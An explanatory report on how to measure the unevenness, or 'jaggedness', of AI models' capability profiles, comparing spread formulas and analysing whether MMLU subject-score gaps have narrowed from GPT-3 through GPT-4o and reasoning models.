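# Measuring how uneven an AI model's abilities are, and whether the unevenness has narrowed since GPT-3

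## What a capability profile is and what its spread means

Unevenness in what an AI model can do is commonly called jaggedness. A single large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will attempt mathematics, translation, legal questions and the description of a photograph, but it does not do them all equally well. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six leading models on a wide range of visual tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 92.5 out of 100 on mathematics problems presented as pictures, where people scored 78.7. On visual recognition, it scored 77.0 and people scored 98.9.

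We have to decide exactly what to measure before we can tell whether such gaps have narrowed since GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A domain is a kind of ability that one or more benchmarks test, such as counting objects or reading printed text. The benchmarks in a study make up its battery. Rasheed and colleagues used a battery of 55 benchmarks and grouped the results into 34 domains, so their table gives 34 scores for GPT-6 Astra. Those scores are the model's capability profile. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Google DeepMind, uses this term for a model's measured results across a chosen set of abilities.

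Spread is how much the scores in one model's profile differ from each other. It doesn't measure how good the model is, since a model that fails everything and a model that excels at everything both have a small spread.

A capability profile describes a model as tested with particular software and settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, when it could carry forward only its own notes. It scored 99.9% when the software also preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

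The human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same test. The group can be very small. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a visual test of 85 items, used three participants, who averaged 96.1%, while Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Rasheed and colleagues used the human scores that each benchmark's makers had published, and only 16 of their 34 domains have one.

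Measuring a model against a human baseline can greatly change the size of a gap. GPT-6 Astra's raw scores for visual mathematics and visual recognition are 15.5 points apart. Compared with human scores, the model is 13.8 points ahead in mathematics and 21.9 behind in recognition, a gap of 35.7 points (calculations made here). The gap grows because the model scores higher in mathematics than in recognition, while people do the reverse. Human ability is uneven too, as the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy pointed out in his *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026). Morris and colleagues account for this by defining a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the typical human pattern, and as jagged only to the extent that it departs from that pattern.

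### Spread, correlation and unreliability

Evidence about one of the following quantities often passes for evidence about another.

- Spread within one model's profile: GPT-6 Astra scores 92.5 on visual mathematics and 77.0 on visual recognition.
- Correlation between benchmarks across many models: models that beat their rivals at visual mathematics tend to beat them at visual logic puzzles too.
- Unreliability on near-identical questions within one domain: a model counts the mugs in one picture correctly and miscounts them in a picture that differs only slightly.

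Only the spread bears directly on whether a model's abilities have evened out.

A high correlation between two abilities is compatible with a large or small spread, though correlation and spread are easily confused. In the results of Rasheed and colleagues, visual mathematics and visual logic correlate across the six models at 0.95, where 1 is the maximum (this report's calculation). Without GPT-6 Astra, which leads on both by more than ten points, the correlation drops to 0.54. All six models scored between 11 and 22 points lower on logic than on mathematics. Subtracting another 30 points from each model's logic score would leave the correlation unchanged but widen the gap between the two scores by 30 points in every profile.

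*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) studied unreliability. It used 544 elementary questions in families of four, each made up of an original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single tries correctly, but averaged only 85.8% on a stricter score that required consistent success across a family. Compounding can explain much of a drop like that, even with no difference between domains. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it gets four answers in a row right about 88.5% of the time (a calculation made here). Unreliability can also mix with differences between domains, as it did in this study, where 73% of the wrong answers were in visual perception.

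Averages can also hide more systematic unreliability. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small model on a million solutions of the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards. But when given a board one move from completion, it made a few wrong moves and failed, assigning the first of them probabilities above 97%. Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the model had very few easy boards to learn from, and a test made of random boards would hardly ever include one. This unevenness occurs within a single narrow domain, so a profile with one entry for "15 puzzle" would show only the 99.9%.

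### Where the vocabulary comes from

Morris and colleagues trace the observation to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that high-level reasoning took computers little computation compared with basic perception. The current wording dates from September 2023, when Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues published *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a report on an experiment with management consultants who used GPT-4. Their "jagged technological frontier" separates tasks that AI does easily from tasks that look about as hard but are beyond its abilities. The experiment measured how people performed with AI help, not how the model scored on its own. In the journal version, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) add that jaggedness is relative to expectations based on human capabilities.

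Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" on 25 July 2024 to describe models that solve complex mathematics problems but struggle with very simple ones. His example was a model that answered incorrectly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. According to *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, replied within minutes with a link to it, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it before.

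The word has since taken on related meanings. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), an economic analysis, applies it to models that answer one prompt well and a similar-looking prompt badly. This is closer to unreliability than to the spread of a profile.

### The model generations

Most of the evidence on change over time concerns OpenAI's models, since they offer the longest public series.

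| Model | Date | What changed in training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion adjustable parameters; the model learned only to predict the next piece of text |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022, in ChatGPT | Further training on example answers that people wrote and on people's ratings of the model's answers |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | A larger training effort and image input; OpenAI withheld most details |
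| o1 | September 2024, as a preview | Reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward for good results, taught it to work through long intermediate steps before answering |
| o3 | April 2025 | Much more reinforcement learning, including practice with tools such as web search |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | A fast model and a reasoning model in one product, with a router that chooses between them |
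| Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra | June and September 2026 | Further reasoning models, with a setting for how much effort goes into an answer |

By late November there was already a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) named it the leader on Kelly and colleagues' test.

The step to o1 has the most obvious bearing on spread. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, as it can with a sum or a piece of code but not with an essay. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* gives this as the reason for larger gains in code and mathematics than in writing or consulting. Morris and colleagues leave the effect of training open. They suggest that rewards for checkable answers may make a profile more jagged, and that more or different data in the initial training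 may make it smoother. Either effect could be the stronger one in any given generation of models.

### Why the trend matters

Two forecasters can agree on how fast a model improves on average and still disagree by years about when its weakest abilities will reach the human baseline. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model is 20 points above the baseline in its best domain and 20 points below it in its worst, and the average of the two rises by 10 points a year. If the gap between them stays constant, the worst domain reaches the baseline in two years. If the gap shrinks by 10 points a year, the worst domain gains 15 points a year and reaches the baseline in sixteen months. If the gap grows by 10 points a year, the worst domain gains only 5 points a year and takes four years.

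A narrowing gap does not always bring the date forward, though. The gap also shrinks when the best domain stalls and the worst keeps improving at its old pace, which leaves the date unchanged. A forecaster needs to know whether the best domain slowed down or the worst sped up.

Other predictions depend on the same trend. Morris and colleagues hypothesize that very uneven systems will complement human workers, who keep an advantage wherever the model is weak. They hypothesize that smoother systems might have little effect on jobs until they become cheaper than people, and then replace workers quickly. They also note that a complex harmful act, such as planning a biological attack, needs several abilities, so weakness in one domain can limit the danger. But a forecaster who tracks only the general level of ability can miss a sudden peak in a single dangerous skill.

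They expect jaggedness to last, but concede that it may be a stage of development that ends once systems can teach themselves whatever abilities they lack.

### The four choices behind every measurement

Each measurement of spread depends on a formula, a baseline, a scale and a set of domains. Researchers can defend different choices for all four, and these choices affect whether the spread appears to grow or shrink over time, and by how much.

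The formula turns a list of scores into one number. That number may be the difference between the best and worst scores, a standard deviation (as in the jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues), or a ratio. An example from Gans, although he built it for unreliability, shows that the choice of formula can change the result. He pictures a model's knowledge as a bridge on pylons, with short spans of 2 metres and long ones of 8. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. Gans concludes that the relative jaggedness is identical, since the long span is still four times the short one. But the difference between the spans has halved, from 6 metres to 3.

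Choosing a baseline means deciding whose performance, if anyone's, to use as the reference. Morris and colleagues describe two main candidates, a representative sample of adults and a sample of experts in the task. Data on average adults is easier to find, but experts matter more for concerns such as hacking or the replacement of skilled workers. A model can perform better than one group and worse than the other in the same domain, so if a study uses experts for some domains and ordinary adults for others, part of the spread it finds will come from the difference between the two groups.

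Scores also need a common scale to be comparable. GPT-6 Astra's profile in Rasheed and colleagues' table includes percentages, a mark of 4.80 out of 5 for image editing, 17.7 decibels for image restoration and an error of 0.63 for judging depth, where lower is better. Even two percentages may not mean the same thing. On ARC-AGI-3, 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as people do on first exposure, rather than a share of correct answers (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

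A study may take its domains from the psychology of human cognition, from lists of practical skills or from records of what people use AI for. The choice of questions within a domain matters just as much. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7 on visual counting in Rasheed and colleagues' battery, but the same model scored 27.5% on counting in *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), even though that benchmark accepted one correct answer in three tries. Su, Lin and colleagues kept only questions that three people had independently answered correctly and that current models did not already solve reliably, so low scores were partly a result of the design. Neither battery can supply a starting point for the trend because GPT-3 could not take images as input, so a comparison that begins in 2020 has to use tests that a text-only model can take.

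## Formulas for the spread of a profile

To see how far the formulas can disagree, suppose three generations of a model take the same four tests, each scored out of 100, and each generation beats the last on every test. All figures are this report's own calculations.

| | First generation | Second generation | Third generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 40, 60, 80, 100 |
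| Mean | 25 | 50 | 70 |
| Range | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Standard deviation | 11.2 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Harmonic mean | 19.2 | 38.4 | 62.3 |

The standard deviation doubles from the first generation to the second and is unchanged in the third. The coefficient of variation is the same in the first two generations and falls by more than a quarter in the third. Whether the spread grew or shrank between the first and third generations therefore depends on the formula.

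### Range and standard deviation

The range is the best score minus the worst. It is usually what people mean when they talk about peaks and valleys. According to *On Jaggedness* (2026), a short essay without data, the range is growing because the best performance keeps rising while the worst remains well below human level.

The range depends only on the highest and lowest scores, and adding a test can widen it but never narrow it. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected range is about 2.3 standard deviations with five tests and 3.7 with twenty (calculated for this report). Two studies of the same model can report very different ranges because one used more tests.

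The standard deviation uses every score. In the first generation's profile, the scores lie 15, 5, 5 and 15 points from their mean. The squares of these distances average 125, and the standard deviation is the square root of 125, or 11.2. Adding the same number of points to every score does not change the standard deviation, which is why it is 22.4 for both the second and third generations.

Some of any measured spread is due to chance. A model with the same ability in every domain would still get slightly different scores, since each test has a limited number of questions. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a study of how language models play strategic games, corrects for this by subtracting the average squared standard error of the scores from the variance (the squared standard deviation), then taking the square root. If each of the first generation's scores had a standard error of 5 points, the correction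 would lower the standard deviation from 11.2 to 10.0 (this report's calculation). Without the correction, a switch from short tests to long ones can look like a narrowing of the profile.

Unlike an ordinary standard deviation, the index in *GENSTRAT* leaves out any smooth trend across five measured characteristics of the games, so it captures only the jumps between games that are similar on those characteristics.

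### The coefficient of variation

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so a 10-point difference counts for more in a model that averages 20 than in one that averages 80.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) proposed a version of this coefficient in *ReLE*, which evaluates 304 models on 22 kinds of ability using tests in Chinese. They first adjust the scores for difficulty, which they estimate from the results of ten strong models. They chose the coefficient partly because it lets them compare models of different overall strength, but they accept that they could also have used the range or the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.

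Fang and colleagues add 0.1 to the mean, on a scale from 0 to 1, to keep the result from becoming extremely large for very weak models. This partly undoes the property they wanted. With the addition, the three example profiles get 0.32, 0.37 and 0.28 (calculated for this report, without the adjustment for difficulty). The step from the first profile to the second, which did not change the plain coefficient, now counts as an increase in unevenness.

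The coefficient also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. In wrong answers, the third generation's results are 60, 40, 20 and 0, and the standard deviation is 22.4, the same as for right answers. But the mean number of errors falls from 75 to 50 to 30 over the three generations, so the coefficient now rises at both steps, from 0.15 to 0.45 to 0.75 (calculated here). Both ways of counting are valid, since successes are suited to comparing what a model can do in different domains and failures to asking where it is most likely to go wrong.

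### The power mean

The power mean is a kind of average and doesn't measure spread directly, but it can penalise uneven profiles. It raises each of the n scores to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root:

power mean = [ (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n ]^(1/p)

With an exponent of 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. Lower exponents give more weight to weak domains. As the exponent approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of the n scores. An exponent of −1 gives the harmonic mean, and as the exponent approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the worst score. For the first generation's profile, these four values are 25, 22.1, 19.2 and 10.

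In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that the exponent should be low because general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, so excellent mathematics should not make up for having no long-term memory. To avoid choosing one exponent, he averages the power mean over all exponents from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure, compared with an ordinary mean of 58%.

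How much weak domains should count depends on what the model is for. *On Jaggedness* notes that if every step of a job must succeed, the chance of finishing it is the product of the chances for each step, so a single weak step can ruin the whole job, but that weak domains do much less damage if people can easily take over the weak steps. A low exponent suits the first kind of job better than the second.

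The power mean has a drawback as a measure of spread because it mixes evenness with general strength. A model that scored 30 on all four tests would be perfectly even, yet its harmonic mean of 30 would be lower than the second generation's 38.4. Dividing the harmonic mean by the ordinary mean removes most of this problem. For the three example profiles, this ratio is 0.77, 0.77 and 0.89 (calculated for this report), the same pattern as the coefficient of variation.

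The other drawback is that a single score of zero makes both the geometric and the harmonic mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant, one millionth. The result depends heavily on the size of that constant. For example, a model with nine scores of 100 and one of zero has a geometric mean of about 16 if the constant is one millionth of a point and 63 if it is one point (calculated for this report).

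### The DeepMind jaggedness index

In January 2026, Morris and colleagues proposed an index that converts scores to a human scale and then takes their standard deviation.

The conversion turns each test score into a z-score, the number of human standard deviations between the model and the human average. For task i, with model score xᵢ, human average μᵢ and human standard deviation σᵢ:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

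The next step clips the z-scores at a limit C, for which they suggest 3, so anything above 3 becomes 3 and anything below −3 becomes −3. Without a limit, one vastly superhuman result could dominate the profile, and a task that no human can do could give an infinite value. They concede that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile, such as the 99th (z = 2.3) or the 99.9th (z = 3.1). They also mention an alternative based on the median absolute deviation (the median distance of scores from their median), which extreme values hardly affect.

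The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the N clipped scores around their mean z̄:

J = √[ (1/N) · Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

J ranges from 0 to C, and is 0 when a model is above or below the human average by the same amount at everything. The change between generations, ΔJ, is the new value minus the old one, so a negative ΔJ means the profile has become more even.

Clipping can make a widening profile appear to narrow. Suppose a model has z-scores of 3 and 0, and its successor has 6 and 1. Without a limit, J rises from 1.5 to 2.5. With a limit of 3, the successor's scores count as 3 and 1, so J falls from 1.5 to 1.0. Once a model's strongest domains have passed the limit, further progress in them no longer affects J, while progress in the weak domains still lowers it.

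Morris and colleagues work through an example with two of Google's models and two tests. One test is the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 15 questions. The other is ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | Mean z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% | | |
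| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 41% (z = −1.02) | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (z = 2.29) | 75% (z = 0.47) | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the standard deviation is half the distance between the two z-scores. The newer model gained about 1.5 human standard deviations on the puzzles and only 0.3 on the mathematics, so J falls by 0.60. Morris and colleagues read this as Gemini becoming smoother "in this simplified scenario". They offer the calculation as an illustration, do not endorse the two benchmarks, and leave the measurement of real models to later research.

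### Testing the example

The two human averages come from very different groups of people. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which runs the AIME, invites students who did exceptionally well in an earlier round of its competitions, so Morris and colleagues describe this baseline as expert. The ARC figures come from *H-ARC* by LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), who recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Nearly 950 of them worked on the set of puzzles behind the 64.2%. Most were given five puzzles, with three attempts at each.

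A z-score of 1.99 thus means far better than gifted mathematics students, while −1.02 means worse than a typical online worker. If ordinary adults had also supplied the AIME baseline, they would presumably have scored so low that both Gemini models would have hit the limit of 3. By this report's own calculation, J would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro, both well above the published figures.

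The number of attempts counted also affects J. On their first try, the workers averaged 47.8%, with a standard deviation of 23.2 points. With those figures for ARC, J is 1.14 and 0.56 for the two models (calculated for this report). Both values are about a third of a point lower than before, so the difference between the models hardly changes.

The 22.8 points is also the wrong standard deviation for z, which should use how much people differ in ability. LeGris and colleagues calculated a success rate for each of 400 puzzles, and 22.8 is the standard deviation of those rates, so it measures how much the puzzles differ in difficulty. About 34% of the workers solved every puzzle they tried and 17% solved none, so the standard deviation across people is at least 33 points. If 33.4 replaced 22.8, J would fall by 0.36 between the two models instead of 0.60 (calculations made for this report).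 However, each worker tried only a handful of puzzles, so part of the variation between them is luck, and the right value for a full-length test is unknown.

Finally, the index J is above zero even for a model with perfect marks on both tests. Its z-scores would be 2.50 for AIME and 1.57 for ARC, which give a J of about 0.47. A model with a perfect ARC score would count as perfectly smooth, with a J of zero, only if it got about 11.7 of the 15 AIME questions right. Zero marks on both tests give a J of about 0.52 (calculations made here). J can be much larger in between, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is 1.50. As models progress from failing both tests to mastering them, J may therefore rise and then fall for reasons that have little to do with how their training changed.

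The decline from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro remains after each of these corrections, though some of them change its size. But it is based on only two tasks, and adding a third could reverse it.

### Generality as success up to a level of difficulty

An older proposal needs neither a human average nor a division of tasks into domains. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) starts from an example in which ordinary variance makes the less general of two imaginary agents look more general. Both agents average 0.625 on six tasks, but the first agent's scores vary much less from task to task (a variance of 0.016, against 0.203 for the second). Each task contains several questions, and sorting these by subject and difficulty shows that the first agent fails every question in one subject,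 while the second answers easy questions reliably and loses its marks on the hard ones.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore call an agent fully general if it solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it. Let h stand for difficulty and ψ(h) for the share of tasks at that difficulty that the agent solves. Then:

capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

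generality = 1 / S

Capability is the sum of the agent's success over all levels of difficulty. M is the same sum with more weight on harder tasks, so for a given capability, M is smallest when all the successes are on the easiest tasks. In that case S is zero and generality is infinite. Although S is called "spread", it measures how successes are scattered over levels of difficulty, not over domains.

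Take tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10, and three agents with a capability of 5 (calculations made here from the formulas):

- The first solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder. M is 12.5, S is 0, and generality is infinite.
- The second solves half the tasks at every level. M is 25, S is 5, and generality is 0.2.
- The third fails everything up to difficulty 5 and solves everything harder. M is 37.5, S is 7.1, and generality is 0.14.

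The metric detects what people usually mean by jaggedness, which is success at hard tasks alongside failure at easy ones. In one of the 2021 experiments, 48 people and 12 computer programs continued letter series like those in intelligence tests. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series that followed such progressions but missed simple series that followed other patterns.

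Measured generality depends on the scale of difficulty, though. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species. The more capable programs tended to be less general under one measure of difficulty (a correlation of −0.32) and very slightly more general under another (0.11). Choosing a scale is even harder for language models, because a model will look less general on a scale based on what people find easy than on one based on what other models find easy. A trend in generality since GPT-3 would mean little unless the same scale were used for every model.

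### What Gans's model predicts

Gans's January 2026 model is a theory of how unevenness should change as AI grows, not a way to score a particular system. In the model, all possible tasks lie along a line, and the points where the AI knows the answer are scattered randomly along it. The AI interpolates between known points, so its expected error is zero at either end of a gap and greatest in the middle.

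Gans treats growth in scale as an increase in λ, the number of known points per unit of length. The average error is 1/(3λ), so doubling λ halves it, and no individual task gets worse. The gaps between known points shrink, but their standard deviation always equals their mean. The unevenness therefore persists, with a coefficient of variation of 1 however large the model becomes. A randomly chosen task still falls in a gap that is, on average, twice the mean length, because long gaps cover more of the line.

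The coefficient stays at 1 largely because Gans assumes that new knowledge is distributed as randomly as the old. The coefficient would fall if developers filled the longest gaps first, which he treats as a separate kind of investment from scale.

His result also depends on looking at gaps, which measure where the AI fails. The model also has a formula for the benefit of using the AI on a task, which is 1 minus the ratio of the expected error to the user's tolerance for error. For a user whose tolerance is twice the average error, the benefit averages 0.50 across tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.45. Doubling the density leaves the gaps as uneven as before relative to their length, but it raises the average benefit to 0.75 and halves the standard deviation to 0.22, so the benefit's coefficient of variation drops from 0.89 to 0.30 (calculated here from Gans's equations).

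### What each measure rewards and ignores

| Measure | What it rewards | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A best and a worst score that lie close together | Every score in between |
| Standard deviation | Scores close to the profile's own mean, in points | The overall level of ability |
| Coefficient of variation | Differences that are small relative to the mean, and so a high mean | Whether the differences have grown in points |
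| Power mean with an exponent below 1 | High scores with no very weak domain | Whether a low result comes from unevenness or from general weakness |
| Jaggedness index J | Strengths and weaknesses that follow the human pattern | The overall level, and any progress beyond the limit C |
| Generality, 1/S | Success at nearly all easier tasks before harder ones | Which domain the failures are in, and how people score |
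| Coefficient of variation of knowledge gaps, in Gans's model | Evenly spaced knowledge | How much the average error has fallen |

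## Raw benchmark scores from GPT-3 onward, and the effect of floors and ceilings

The simplest way to look for a trend is to compare the raw scores of several generations of models on the same test, with no human baseline. The longest record of this kind began with *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MMLU. The test has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average.

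GPT-3 averaged 43.9%, with a high of 69% in US foreign policy and a low of 26% in college chemistry. Nine of its ten weakest subjects were science or mathematics subjects that involve calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues called the performance lopsided and noted that, unlike a human professional, GPT-3 did not excel in any subject.

They also tested three smaller versions of GPT-3, which averaged between 24.9% and 26.0%. The largest of the three scored between 24.3% and 27.1% in each of their four subject groups. By any measure of spread, this model was much more even than the full GPT-3, because it was guessing at nearly everything.

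### The MMLU profile from GPT-3 to GPT-4o

*LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its first Llama models, lists subject scores for GPT-3 and two later DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Across 54 of the subjects, the standard deviation was 10.9 points for GPT-3, 16.6 for Gopher and 18.6 for Chinchilla, and the range grew from 43 points to 60.5 and then 61 (calculations made here). According to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced Chinchilla, it was the first model to pass 90% in any subject, and it did so in four. Its score in abstract algebra was still only 31%. Raw scores therefore became much more uneven across subjects in the first two years after GPT-3.

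GPT-4o, released in May 2024, represents the GPT-4 generation in this comparison. *MMLU-SR* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) lists its subject scores in the humanities and social sciences, and its averages for all four subject groups. The table compares the three models on the 23 subjects for which all three have scores, and on two of the group averages. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The means, ranges, standard deviations and gaps are this report's calculations.

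| | GPT-3 (2020) | Chinchilla (2022) | GPT-4o (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 23 subjects | 49.5 | 75.8 | 89.2 |
| Range | 43.0 | 58.7 | 27.3 |
| Standard deviation | 10.4 | 17.2 | 7.6 |
| Social sciences, group average | 50.4 | 79.3 | 90.6 |
| STEM, group average | 36.7 | 54.9 | 77.1 |
| Gap between the two groups | 13.7 | 24.4 | 13.5 |

On the 23 subjects, the spread rose by about two thirds and then fell to less than half its peak, ending below GPT-3's level. But those subjects include no natural science or mathematics, and STEM was the weakest group for all three models. The gap between social sciences and STEM was almost the same for GPT-4o as for GPT-3.

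### Why the spread of raw scores rises and then falls

A four-option multiple-choice test cannot show differences between domains in which a model knows nothing, because the model scores about 25% in all of them, or between domains it has mastered. Raw scores spread out between these two extremes, even if the model's relative strengths stay the same.

To see how large this effect is, we need a scale for ability that has no floor or ceiling. The usual choice is log-odds. If a model knows the answer to a share p of the questions in a domain, its odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. Knowing half the answers gives log-odds of 0, knowing 73% gives +1, and knowing 99.3% gives +5. If the model guesses whenever it does not know, its accuracy on a four-option test at log-odds a is:

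accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

Now take a model whose ability in one domain is always 2 log-odds units higher than in another, and let both improve at the same pace:

| Abilities in the two domains | Accuracy in each | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| −3 and −1 | 28.6% and 45.2% | 17 |
| −1 and +1 | 45.2% and 79.8% | 35 |
| +1 and +3 | 79.8% and 96.4% | 17 |
| +3 and +5 | 96.4% and 99.5% | 3 |

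The gap in accuracy doubles, halves and then nearly disappears, while the gap in ability stays the same. The accuracy gap is widest when the two scores lie on either side of 62.5%, halfway between the floor and the ceiling. GPT-3's average on MMLU was well below that point, Chinchilla's (67.6%) was just above it, and GPT-4o's was far above it. We should therefore expect the spread in scores to rise and then fall even if the underlying gaps in ability stay constant.

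The formula is only an approximation. A model that can rule out two of four options and guesses between the others will score above 25%, and one that tends to pick plausible wrong options can score below it, as Gopher did in high school mathematics (23.7%). No one has proved that equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in ability either, although many of the statistical models that place benchmarks on a common ability scale make the same assumption.

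### How much of the narrowing a constant gap explains

The gap between social sciences and STEM is the clearest case. In log-odds, it was 1.0 for GPT-3, 1.4 for Chinchilla and 1.1 for GPT-4o (calculated here). The gap in accuracy grew by nearly 80% and then shrank by almost half, but the underlying gap changed much less. (The first two models' group averages give more weight to subjects with more questions, and GPT-4o's do not, so small differences mean little.)

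We can estimate what GPT-4o's scores on the 23 subjects would have been if it had kept Chinchilla's gaps by converting Chinchilla's scores to log-odds, adding the same amount to each until the average accuracy matches GPT-4o's 89.2%, and converting back. The standard deviation of the resulting scores is 13.4 points, compared with 17.2 for Chinchilla and 7.6 for GPT-4o. Constant gaps in log-odds would therefore produce about 40% of the apparent narrowing (3.8 of 9.6 points).

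The rest comes from three subjects in which Chinchilla was close to guessing:

- Formal logic rose from 33.3% to 73.0%.
- Moral scenarios, which asks whether described actions are wrong, rose from 36.5% to 81.3%.
- Econometrics rose from 38.6% to 71.1%.

In the other 20 subjects, the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 8.3 to 5.5 points, but in log-odds it rose slightly, from 0.59 to 0.70 (calculated here). The gaps between these subjects therefore show no sign of narrowing once we allow for the ceiling.

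Even the three subjects that caught up may exaggerate the change. Chinchilla did worse than the older Gopher in only four subjects, including these three, so its scores were unusually uneven to begin with. The score for moral scenarios also depends heavily on format. When Wang and colleagues replaced key words in the answer options with arbitrary names, which they first defined (for example, "Suppose 'Jack' means 'True'"), GPT-4o's accuracy in that subject dropped from 81.3% to 14.3%.

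Starting from GPT-3 instead of Chinchilla gives a less stable answer. If GPT-3's gaps had stayed constant, the standard deviation would have risen from 10.4 to 12.6 points by the time the average reached GPT-4o's level. Without moral scenarios, it would have fallen from 9.3 to 8.3, compared with an actual 7.6 for GPT-4o. Including that subject reverses the prediction because GPT-3 scored 26% in it, which is so close to the floor that we can tell almost nothing from it about how far behind the model was.

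### Small tests and wrong answer keys

Each MMLU subject has at least 100 test questions. With exactly 100, a score has a standard error of 5 points at 50% accuracy and 3 points at 90%, which is large enough to make comparisons between individual subjects unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues remarked that GPT-3 did better in college mathematics (35.0%) than in elementary mathematics (29.9%), but chance would produce a difference of about that size in a subject with only 100 questions.

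The overall pattern remains after removing sampling error. If each of the 23 subjects had only 100 questions, the standard deviations of GPT-3, Chinchilla and GPT-4o would fall to 9.1, 16.7 and 7.0 (calculated here). The range is less reliable, because chance tends to raise the highest score and lower the lowest.

Faulty questions are a bigger problem for strong models. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) reports errors in 6.49% of MMLU questions overall, but in 57% of the virology questions. A model that knows the right answer loses the mark if the answer key is wrong, so the real ceiling is below 100% and differs between subjects. Virology scores rose only 7.6 points from GPT-3 (46.0%) to Chinchilla (53.6%), while the average subject gained more than 20 points.

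*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) rechecked a sample of questions and found the most errors in virology, logical fallacies, college chemistry, professional law and human sexuality. One version of Llama 3.1 ranked 16th among the models on the virology questions, but first when the faulty ones were removed. *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* (2024) lists professional law, moral scenarios and security studies among the subjects in which GPT-4-Turbo made more mistakes, and suggests ambiguous answer keys and too little training data as possible reasons. These are counts of mistakes, which can be higher simply because a subject has more questions.

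If the errors were spread evenly, they would only lower the ceiling and compress strong models' scores sooner. Uneven errors can also create differences between subjects that don't reflect the model's abilities. Suppose a model would answer every question correctly, but errors in the answer key limit its score to 60% in one of the 57 subjects. Its scores would have a range of 40 points and a standard deviation of 5.3 (calculated here), not far below what GPT-4o shows on its 23 subjects. Memorised test questions can also distort a profile by raising scores in some subjects more than others.

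### Reasoning models

MMLU scores were already near the ceiling when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives overall scores of 88.0% for GPT-4o, 92.3% for the preview version of o1 and 90.8% for o1 itself, although o1 is the stronger model. OpenAI states that o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects but charts only seven, so readers can't calculate the spread across all subjects.

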